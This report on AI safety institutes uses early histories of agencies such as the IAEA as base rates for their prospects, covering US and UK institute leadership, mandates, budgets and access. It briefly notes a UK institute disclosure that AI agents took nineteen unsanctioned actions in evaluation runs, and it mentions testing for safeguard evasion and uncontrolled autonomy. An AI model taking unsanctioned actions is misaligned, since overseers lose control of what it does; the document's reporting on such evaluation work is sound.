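# Early histories of technical agencies as base rates for judging AI safety institutes

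## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Most cannot regulate the companies that build the models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed within months. In their first three years, some institutes changed names and received new instructions, some lost directors, and the British one temporarily lost early access to new American models.

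Anyone who follows the institutes therefore has a practical problem, and the American one is the clearest example. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In this report, "the US center" refers to it under all three names. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. By November, the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

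That could mean the center is failing, or it could be normal for a three-year-old agency. Some critics told ABC News they feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings, while other observers expected the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both groups rely on the same few facts about one case. Older technical agencies provide other evidence, because we know what they were like at the same age and what became of them.

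### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that all three are government bodies centred on technical experts, with a mandate tied to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation, which means running a model through tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Early evaluations at the UK institute (the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act by itself in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards.

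Research, work on standards, cooperation with other governments and advice all grow out of the testing. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes the institutes as a source of expertise that helps policymakers form risk-based strategies. The UK institute's founding mission, quoted in *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

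AI safety institutes differ a lot in size and ambition. In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's institute announced that it would not do its own research and development and planned to use evaluations from partner institutes.

Most AI safety institutes lack legal power. The UK institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, so it depends on companies' goodwill. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which excludes the United States and China, finds that eleven of the twenty have an evaluation body. Only one of those bodies, the European Union's AI Office, can act on what it finds. It is also a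 regulator, and can request information from developers and impose sanctions.

Araujo and colleagues argue that lacking these powers helped the institutes at the start by keeping them small, quick and clear of some political fights. They also think that government status helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refused could expect tougher rules later. If they are right, voluntary access depends on companies continuing to expect this.

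### Base rates and reference classes

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked the members to write down privately how long they would need to finish a draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that those he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years. Fox's own private estimate had been about two years. The book took eight years to finish, and nobody ever used it.

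Fox's 40 percent is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases, used as the starting estimate for a new one. The teams that Fox had in mind are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called a forecast that starts from such a class the "outside view", and one built from the details of the case at hand the "inside view". Fox's survey was informal, and Kahneman calls the close match between forecast and result a fluke. The base rate was still useful because it gave the team a roughly correct estimate, which differed by several years from its own plans.

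Choosing the class is the hard part. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives the example of a publisher forecasting the sales of a new book. The class of all hard-cover novels is large, so its average is well known, but the books in it may be too unlike the new one. Earlier books by the same author are a closer comparison, but the new book's sales may well fall outside their range. An AI safety institute presents much the same problem. The class of all government agencies includes bodies as different from it as pension offices and fisheries boards. A class of state bodies that test a dangerous, privately built technology and cannot regulate it would contain little besides the institutes. Any useful class lies somewhere between these two, and reasonable people will define it differently.

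Kahneman and Tversky concede that almost no relevant record exists for some questions. They suggest forecasting a different quantity as a partial solution. For example, it is easier to compare unlike development projects by the percentage each went over budget than by their costs. We can compare agencies in a similar way. Although a nuclear inspection cannot be ranked against a climate report, we can ask whether the agencies that produced them lasted, gained authority and did their job.

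Their other lesson is that an estimate should fall between the base rate and one's impression of the case, and closer to the base rate the worse such impressions have predicted results in the past. If an editor's enthusiasm has never predicted sales, the editor should forecast average sales for every manuscript, even a favorite. By the same rule, alarm at a vacant director's post should count only to the extent that such vacancies went with poor results at earlier agencies.

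People find it unnatural to judge a case by base rates. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. People are more prone to this with AI than with most subjects. AI may also be partly unique, but that claim needs its own argument.

### Four older bodies

The most common comparisons are with nuclear power, aviation and climate science. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who study the powers and structure of American nuclear and aviation regulators as possible blueprints for AI oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency that would set safeguard standards, carry out inspections, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. Variengien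 and Martinet note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change inspired the international report on AI safety, to which the institutes could contribute.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, so far as it could, that its help did not serve any military purpose.

The US Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 to license civilian nuclear plants and regulate their safety. The NRC opened in January 1975 and took over this work from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a dual mandate, meaning a duty both to promote an industry and to oversee its safety.

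Federal oversight of American aviation began in 1926, when a new law required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and promote air commerce. The present regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began in 1958 as an independent agency with a slightly different name.

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess what scientists know about climate change, its effects and the possible responses. It does no research of its own and has no power over anyone.

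All four still exist, so studying them alone risks survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that lasted. The count also has to include bodies that failed.

### What to record about each agency

To compare agencies this different, one has to put the same questions to each. The questions about early signs cover the formative period, meaning the first ten years of an agency, or of its legal predecessor where an older body did the same work. The institutes have used up only about three of their ten years. The signs are these:

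- changes of leader, including how long each one stayed and whether the post then stood empty
- mandate shifts, meaning changes in what a government tells the agency to do
- budget and staff, where the loss of a few people matters far more to a body of a dozen than to one of a thousand
- access and legal powers: what the agency may see, who can refuse it, and what it can do about a refusal
- the first public failure, meaning an error, an accident or a missed danger that outsiders can see

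"Turbulence" here means an early loss of leaders, budget, staff, access or independence, or a threat of abolition. A mandate shift may come with turbulence but does not count as turbulence itself, because some shifts leave an agency stronger.

Mandate shifts come in four types. A widening adds tasks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want one for the UK institute, so that it supports Britain's market in AI testing services, and they say this would need a political decision. A narrowing removes tasks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts at the UK institute in 15 months, first from broad AI safety towards national security and then to a new name that made the change formal. Both steps go in the same direction, so one narrowing in two stages describes them about as well. A redirection replaces one purpose with another. The US center's 2025 name change, which dropped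 "safety" and added "innovation", looks like a redirection, but a name is weak evidence of what the staff do. A separation splits promotion from oversight, as when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

A public failure may discredit an agency, or it may become a focusing event, meaning an accident or discovery that makes a political system change the agency's powers. The institutes have had nothing on the scale of a reactor accident. One small candidate is the UK institute's July 2026 disclosure, which Schwab and colleagues mention, that AI agents took nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten of its evaluation runs.

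Effectiveness, the other side of the comparison, covers three separate outcomes. Survival means that the agency, or an identifiable successor, still does the work, whatever its name. Authority gained means new legal powers, better access, or a record of other people acting on its findings. Task performance means how well the agency does what its founders created it to do. Performance is the hardest to judge, because years without an accident can come from good oversight or from luck.

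It would be easier to give each agency a single grade, but the outcomes come apart too readily. An agency can keep its budget and its building for decades while it neglects its task, and a government can close one that was doing good work. The UK institute already shows a gap of this kind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it highly effective and point to dozens of vulnerabilities it has found, to testing tools that other organisations have adopted and to the talent it has brought into government. Schwab and colleagues, looking at the same body, stress that it cannot make a company change a model whatever its tests turn up. These judgments conflict only if effectiveness is one thing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are talking about performance, and Schwab and colleagues about authority. (The praise needs some discount in any case. It comes from an opinion piece, and the claim about vulnerabilities rests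 on the annual report of the government department to which the AI Security Institute belongs.)

### Two readings of early trouble

On one reading, early trouble is normal and fades. A new agency has few allies and no settled procedures, and its founders defined its job before anyone had done it. The people who launch it often come from outside government and don't plan to stay. New ministers like to rename agencies. Even a sudden change of mandate can mean that the government has learned what the agency is good at. On this view, agencies with rough beginnings should look much like agencies with smooth ones after ten or twenty years.

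The rival reading is that early conditions have lasting effects, and organisation scholars have a theory of how this happens. The first staff choose the next staff. Companies that get used to sharing their models voluntarily will resist being required to. A legislature that granted no powers at the founding, when attention was highest, may not reconsider until something goes wrong. On this view, agencies that had a rough start should still have weaker powers or do poorer work decades later.

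To tell whether a troubled beginning predicts failure, we have to count troubled beginnings among failed agencies as well as successful ones, however striking the successful examples are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 past agencies turned out well and 40 badly, and that 45 of the 60 and 30 of the 40 lost a director early. Because three quarters of each group lost a director, learning that an agency has lost one leaves its chance of a good outcome at 60 percent (45 of 75). If only 15 of the 60 good agencies had lost a director, against the same 30 of the 40 bad ones, the same news would cut that chance to one in three (15 of 45).

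The answer may also differ from sign to sign. A government can fill a vacant post in a few weeks, but granting a missing legal power usually requires a statute. Some events can be read both ways. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and access returned after 17 days. The interruption itself was trivial, but it ended because the US government changed its mind, and the institute had no legal means to insist on access.

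## What happened to the AI safety institutes from 2023 to 2026

### The US center under its first two names

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The administration created the institute without Congress and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and leaves enforcement to others. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became director in February 2024.

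In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year it had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both jointly with the British institute. The agreements were voluntary, and the companies signed them with an administration that had less than five months left in office.

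President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Elizabeth Kelly left in February. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His new instructions were for it to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing AI, assess foreign models, and help resist foreign regulation that the administration thought burdensome.

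The center's technical work changed less than the language used to describe it. Its instructions still included testing for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that judged models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to be behind American ones in performance and security. According to Transformer's summer 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, two people familiar with the center said its testing and research continued much as they had under Biden. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined in 2024, was still its head of AI safety.

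### Lost directors and unpublished tests

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. ABC News reports that the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director since then, and that other staff have left.

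Meanwhile, the center's access to models grew in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements, joining the two companies that had signed in 2024. That same month, the Commerce Department removed the section describing the new agreements from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

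The clearest test of the center's influence also came in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of concerns that users could get around their safeguards. The center is part of that department and had apparently tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline. Officials had reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. Yet Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. The center's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision.

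This account warrants caution because much of it comes from unnamed sources and the article argues for a stronger center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials soon after the White House first responded to Mythos, so the center was not entirely excluded. But no law required anyone to wait for its findings or act on them.

### The autumn 2026 renaming and the White House

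The center's third name, which ends in "Super Intelligence", probably means less than its second. It fits a wider change of vocabulary. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By 30 September the new term headed NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017. The 2025 renaming came with new instructions, but ABC News mentions none this time.

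The change in reporting lines matters more. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in an article ABC News carried in November, that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Outsiders can check little about an informal arrangement, because no published order sets out who may see a draft finding or ask for changes to it.

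Other parts of the government were also taking up AI safety. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Transformer had earlier reported that the center would play a "crucial" part in the planned standards, but outsiders cannot confirm this until the White House publishes the framework. On 4 October the president announced a task force to coordinate AI policy, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Five days later the task force, rather than the center, told developers that they must report security incidents involving their models.

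### Budgets, and why the comparisons differ

ABC News puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and the UK institute's at "almost six times" as much, which makes the center's budget a little over one-sixth of the UK institute's. The estimates differ because Transformer counts a loan in addition to the $10 million that Congress appropriates each year. The loan, from a federal fund for upgrading government technology called the Technology Modernization Fund, was $10 million spread over two years, and Transformer adds half of it to the year's appropriation.

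Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Comparisons that use Britain's original £100 million are less reliable, because that was start-up money, whereas the American $10 million is an annual figure. The smaller American number is better for judging the center's stability, because the loan runs out after two years and the center would then need a larger appropriation to stay the same size.

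The British and American institutes differ less in staff than in funding. Transformer puts the British institute's staff at more than three times the American center's and describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

### Bills in Congress

Since no statute lists the center's duties, an administration can change or drop them without asking Congress. Two proposals from the first half of 2026 would have put the duties in statute. One, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June, would write the center's existing functions into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more funding, but a procedural rule limits such bills to a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers.

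The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted, was more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million and move the center out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The center would license private auditors, and large AI developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and it lost most Democratic support as a result. Its sponsors had not introduced it by summer and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

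By December the debate had moved on to creating a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals to set one up in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None was law on 4 December, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The smaller increase had not reached the center by November, when ABC News still gave its allocation as $10 million.

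The late proposals differ in kind from the summer ones. The AI Security and Innovation Act would mostly protect what the center already does, while a regulator could act on test results. Such a regulator might absorb the center, or the center might remain a small, separate laboratory with much less power than the regulator.

### The UK institute

Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, to which the government committed £100 million in April 2023. In June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The group recruited researchers over the summer and became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, then the AI Safety Institute in November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The British institute already had money, staff and several months of work behind it when the American one had only been announced.

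In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, its fourth name in under two years. Kyle tied its work more closely to national security and crime and said that it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its core programme of testing models for dangerous capabilities. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote that the mission had "sharpened and accelerated" during the year. Beaumont had good reason to present the year favourably, but the institute's output does not suggest that it was scaling back.

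Its leaders changed too. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had run the taskforce, was the first director. Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI, held the post by September 2026 and was sharing it with Nate Burnikell by November. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had left by October 2026. This is a fair amount of turnover for three years, but the institute never seems to have gone long without a leader, and no minister is known to have dismissed a director.

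The institute kept growing through these changes. By July 2026, it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). It had also signed access agreements with the major developers and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. In assessing its own work, the department calls the institute the world's leading government body of its kind.

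The companies' own documentation is better evidence, because a company gains little by crediting a tester with flaws that did not exist. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The lack of US findings is harder to interpret, since any that the center shared privately might not appear in these documents.

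Some of the AI Security Institute's published work also gives governments numbers they would otherwise lack. In one study, the institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that the leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use the current gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

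The British institute also has better connections inside government than its American counterpart. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency. Transformer concludes that the British institute has more influence across government than the American one.

### Seventeen days, or about forty

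The institute's weak point was access to models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of US organisations without submitting it to the UK institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. OpenAI's Astra model, released the same week, did go through British testing.

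On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. Two days later the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. If that is true, either US agencies had finished reviewing Astra before the British tested it or the administration did not apply the policy consistently.

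The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. The companies and the president's representatives did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

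Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between those two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the journalist Ross Kelly (2026) dates the launch of Mythos 5.1 to 1 September, about 40 days before the reported reversal. It is unclear how many of those days were due to the White House. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access, which suggests officials were already involved.

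Once a model is on general release, the institute can test it like any other customer. In September, the institute lost the chance to find flaws before public release and, with Mythos 5.1, the chance to test that model at all.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

Seven weeks after the reversal, the institute's two directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI might eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. They believed, again with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s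 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter also described "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham read passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day and published the letter that afternoon. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He hopes to secure the agreement, called the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's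 expertise to AI companies and other governments.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he told the committee that his intervention also came out of conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Liam Byrne, the MP who had asked the question, noted that the principles echoed a report he and his colleagues had issued two weeks earlier. The letter probably shaped the timing and tone of the announcement more than its content. Even so, few bodies of this size can send a prime minister a technical judgment and have him read it out in parliament the next day.

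The institute gained new work from the episode but no new legal powers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation, but they can still decline. Any gain in funding is less certain. The government's Budget had put another £500 million into several purposes, including testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office does not give the institute's share.

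### Other institutes and their network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, some set up with British help. Japan opened its institute in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea followed that November. France chose in early 2025 to coordinate existing public laboratories instead of building a new one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to connect their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped the word from their own names. The network's members still share testing methods. The newer institutes have short public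 records, so the comparison with older agencies has to rest mainly on the American and British ones.

### Coding the two bodies

The table applies the scheme for early signs and outcomes to both bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

| | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Three directors gone, one after four days; no permanent director since summer 2026 | At least two changes of director; no long vacancy known |
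| Budget and staff | No known budget cut; some departures | Growth to over 100 technical staff |
| Access | Agreements with five developers; no known loss | Interrupted in September and October 2026 |
| Independence | Publication stopped; informal reporting to the White House | No known loss |
| Mandate shift | Redirection in 2025 | Narrowing by 2025; widening begun in November 2026 |
| Authority gained | None visible | More influence on ministers; no legal powers |
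| Performance | Testing continues; no published assessments since June 2026 | Many models tested; companies credit it with finding flaws |

The US center clearly counts as turbulent. It lost leaders, staff and control over its own findings. Independence is the least certain of these entries, because the center always belonged to a department under a political appointee and never had formal protection. But it has stopped publishing its assessments, which is a real loss regardless of its legal position. Nobody appears to be trying to close it. Transformer judged in the summer that the administration had sidelined the center without threatening its existence.

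The UK institute had some ordinary leadership turnover and one serious disruption, a loss of early access. The loss was very short, but it belongs in the record because most of the institute's testing depends on early access and because a foreign government caused the interruption.

The change in the American center's mandate is a redirection because the new instructions changed whom the center was meant to serve, even though much of its testing stayed the same. Someone who gave more weight to the center's daily work might call it a narrowing towards national security, like the British change. The UK institute's new tasks on international standards are a widening if they last beyond the G20 presidency.

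The UK institute's performance is much easier to judge than the US center's. The UK institute finds flaws that companies acknowledge, and it publishes measurements that others can check. Its founding aim of minimising surprise is a harder standard. When Burnham announced his plans in November 2026, he said that advanced models were improving "much faster than anyone expected". The institute had warned him, but he was evidently still surprised. The US center's halt to publication has removed most of the evidence an outsider would need. Its tests may be as good as they were in 2024, or the departures may have made them worse, and the public record since June 2026 doesn't show which.

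## The International Atomic Energy Agency: from fuel broker to inspector

The IAEA is now best known for its work against the spread of nuclear weapons, as Davenport (2022) notes in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, but its founders intended it mainly to broker nuclear fuel. By 1960, when the agency was three years old and had 465 staff, that plan had already failed, and the agency had not yet carried out an inspection.

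David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which the agency published in 1997 for its fortieth anniversary, gives a detailed account of the agency's first decades. Fischer helped to negotiate its founding treaty, the Statute, and held senior posts there until the early 1980s. These ties are a reason to discount his praise somewhat, but he is frank about the agency's failures, and many of his figures come from official records.

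### A bank for uranium

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers hand over part of their uranium and other fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would store, guard and distribute the material for peaceful uses, especially generating electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower also hoped that the plan, known as Atoms for Peace, would shrink the stocks available for weapons. He saw it as an advantage that the plan could start without a worldwide inspection system, which the earlier UN Atomic Energy Commission had failed to agree on.

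A conference of 81 nations approved the Statute unanimously in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The United States offered the new agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the fissile form of the metal, and promised to match what others gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Almost none of this uranium reached the agency's headquarters in Vienna. The agency never needed the storage facilities and guards that the Statute allowed it to have.

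The bank failed partly because it had few potential customers. Nuclear power developed more slowly than Eisenhower had expected, and by 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material, as Fischer recalls in the 1987 article *Looking back*. A country that wanted a reactor could buy one directly from the supplier more quickly and at no extra cost. The United States, the agency's main sponsor, also preferred to make its own deals because it could then choose its partners, whereas the agency would have had to serve any member.

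A few countries did use the agency as a broker. Yugoslavia bought an American power reactor through it, which made the agency the legal supplier. When a 1978 US law required new terms, Yugoslav ministers went to Vienna to ask the agency for help. The agency's head raised the matter with the American vice-president, without success.

Meanwhile, the agency had found other work. It helped developing countries use radioactive isotopes in medicine and farming, which the Statute does not explicitly mention, and in 1961 it opened a laboratory outside Vienna. Other UN agencies already did some of this. By 1961, Fischer writes, people were asking whether it had been sensible to set up an elaborate new body for such services.

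### Cole, Eklund and the board

Many delegations had understood that the first director general would be a scientist from a neutral country. In August 1957 the New York Times reported that the United States would instead propose Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The Soviet Union recorded its objection but did not insist on a vote. Cole took office at the end of the year with little experience of diplomacy or administration. He soon annoyed the Western Europeans as well, because they thought his projects were expensive.

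The Board of Governors, the group of member states that makes most of the agency's decisions, met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958. It spent 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for a division of inspectors. A dispute over giving consultative status to a left-wing federation of scientific workers lasted nearly two years, until members quietly abandoned the whole procedure. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official who sometimes attended, said the Cold War raged more violently on the Board than in the UN.

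The agency's most serious setback came in 1958, when the United States agreed on a joint power reactor programme with EURATOM, the nuclear body of six Western European countries, and accepted EURATOM's own inspections as a substitute for the IAEA's. Cole protested by telegram to Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American governor on the board, warned the State Department that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

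Eisenhower let the agreement go ahead. He and the State Department wanted to strengthen Western European institutions and tie West Germany to them, and EURATOM already had an inspection system while the IAEA had none. The decision kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe for nearly two decades. It also gave the Soviet Union less reason to support them, since they would not inspect West Germany, whose nuclear industry worried Moscow most.

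When Cole's term ended in 1961, the Americans backed a neutral scientist after all, Sigvard Eklund of Sweden. The Soviet Union supported the Indonesian ambassador. The annual conference of all members confirmed Eklund by 46 votes to 16, with 5 abstentions. The Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, walked out, announcing that he would neither speak to Eklund nor answer his letters. The hostility soon passed, and Eklund stayed for twenty years, with Soviet support each time he came up for reappointment.

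The agency's budget and staff grew despite these quarrels. Its regular budget rose from about $3.5 million in 1958 to $5.8 million in 1960 and $7.9 million in 1965, not adjusted for inflation. Its staff grew from 424 in 1959 to 648 in 1965.

### The first safeguards

Safeguards are measures for verifying that a country is not diverting nuclear material or equipment from peaceful to military use. The country keeps records and submits reports, which inspectors check by visiting its plants.

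India led the opposition to safeguards among developing countries, with Soviet backing. In June 1958 the board voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal to delay creating a safeguards division. The following month, Cole appointed the division's first member, the Canadian physicist Roger Smith.

The first case was a Japanese research reactor, for which Canada was providing three tons of natural uranium. The two governments asked the agency to apply safeguards, partly to break the deadlock on the board. The board approved the request in January 1959 by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The rules applied only to that reactor, and negotiating new ones for every shipment would have been slow, so several governors asked for a general system.

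The agency adopted its first safeguards document in January 1961, after another 18 months or so of argument. It covered reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, which meant mostly research reactors. A second document, in June, dealt with inspectors. The Statute had promised them access "at all times to all places and data". Under the new procedures they normally had to give at least a week's notice, and the host country could refuse any individual inspector and decide where they entered and which route they took. Fischer thinks the Statute should have spelled out inspectors' rights in more detail, because governments weakened them when they wrote the procedures.

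The first inspection took place in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. In June 1963 the Soviet Union switched from opposing safeguards to supporting them. Emelyanov told a startled board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, the long-serving French governor, attributed the change mainly to better relations between the superpowers after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union had also helped China towards a bomb before the two countries fell out. Fischer believes the underlying cause was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. On any of these accounts, the agency's own performance had little to do with the event that saved its main function.

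India also let the board extend the rules to large reactors in 1963, possibly because it was buying such reactors from Canada and the United States and the sales depended on safeguards. In 1965 the board adopted a simpler system that covered reactors of every size. It added reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968.

The United States now insisted on IAEA safeguards in its new nuclear agreements outside EURATOM. Every partner except Japan objected at first, but they needed American supplies. The agency had agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors in June 1964, and with 32 states covering 78 reactors six years later.

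### Whole countries under safeguards

The 1965 safeguards system covered only the plants and material listed in each agreement. On the morning of 18 May 1974, Dimitri Perricos, an IAEA inspector in India, learned from the newspapers that the country had just exploded a nuclear device, according to Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*. India had never agreed to place its whole programme under safeguards, so Perricos and his colleague had no right to inspect the rest of the programme.

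The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, closed this gap for the countries that joined. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. A committee of 48 states wrote the model agreement in eight months, finishing in March 1971. This was quick compared with the hiring of the first safeguards staff, which took up 25 meetings.

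The agency's inspection method is close to auditing. Each plant consists of one or more areas where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator calculates the expected stock of nuclear material by adding what came in to the opening stock and subtracting what went out. The difference between the expected stock and the measured stock is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors check the books and take their own measurements, normally at points agreed in advance.

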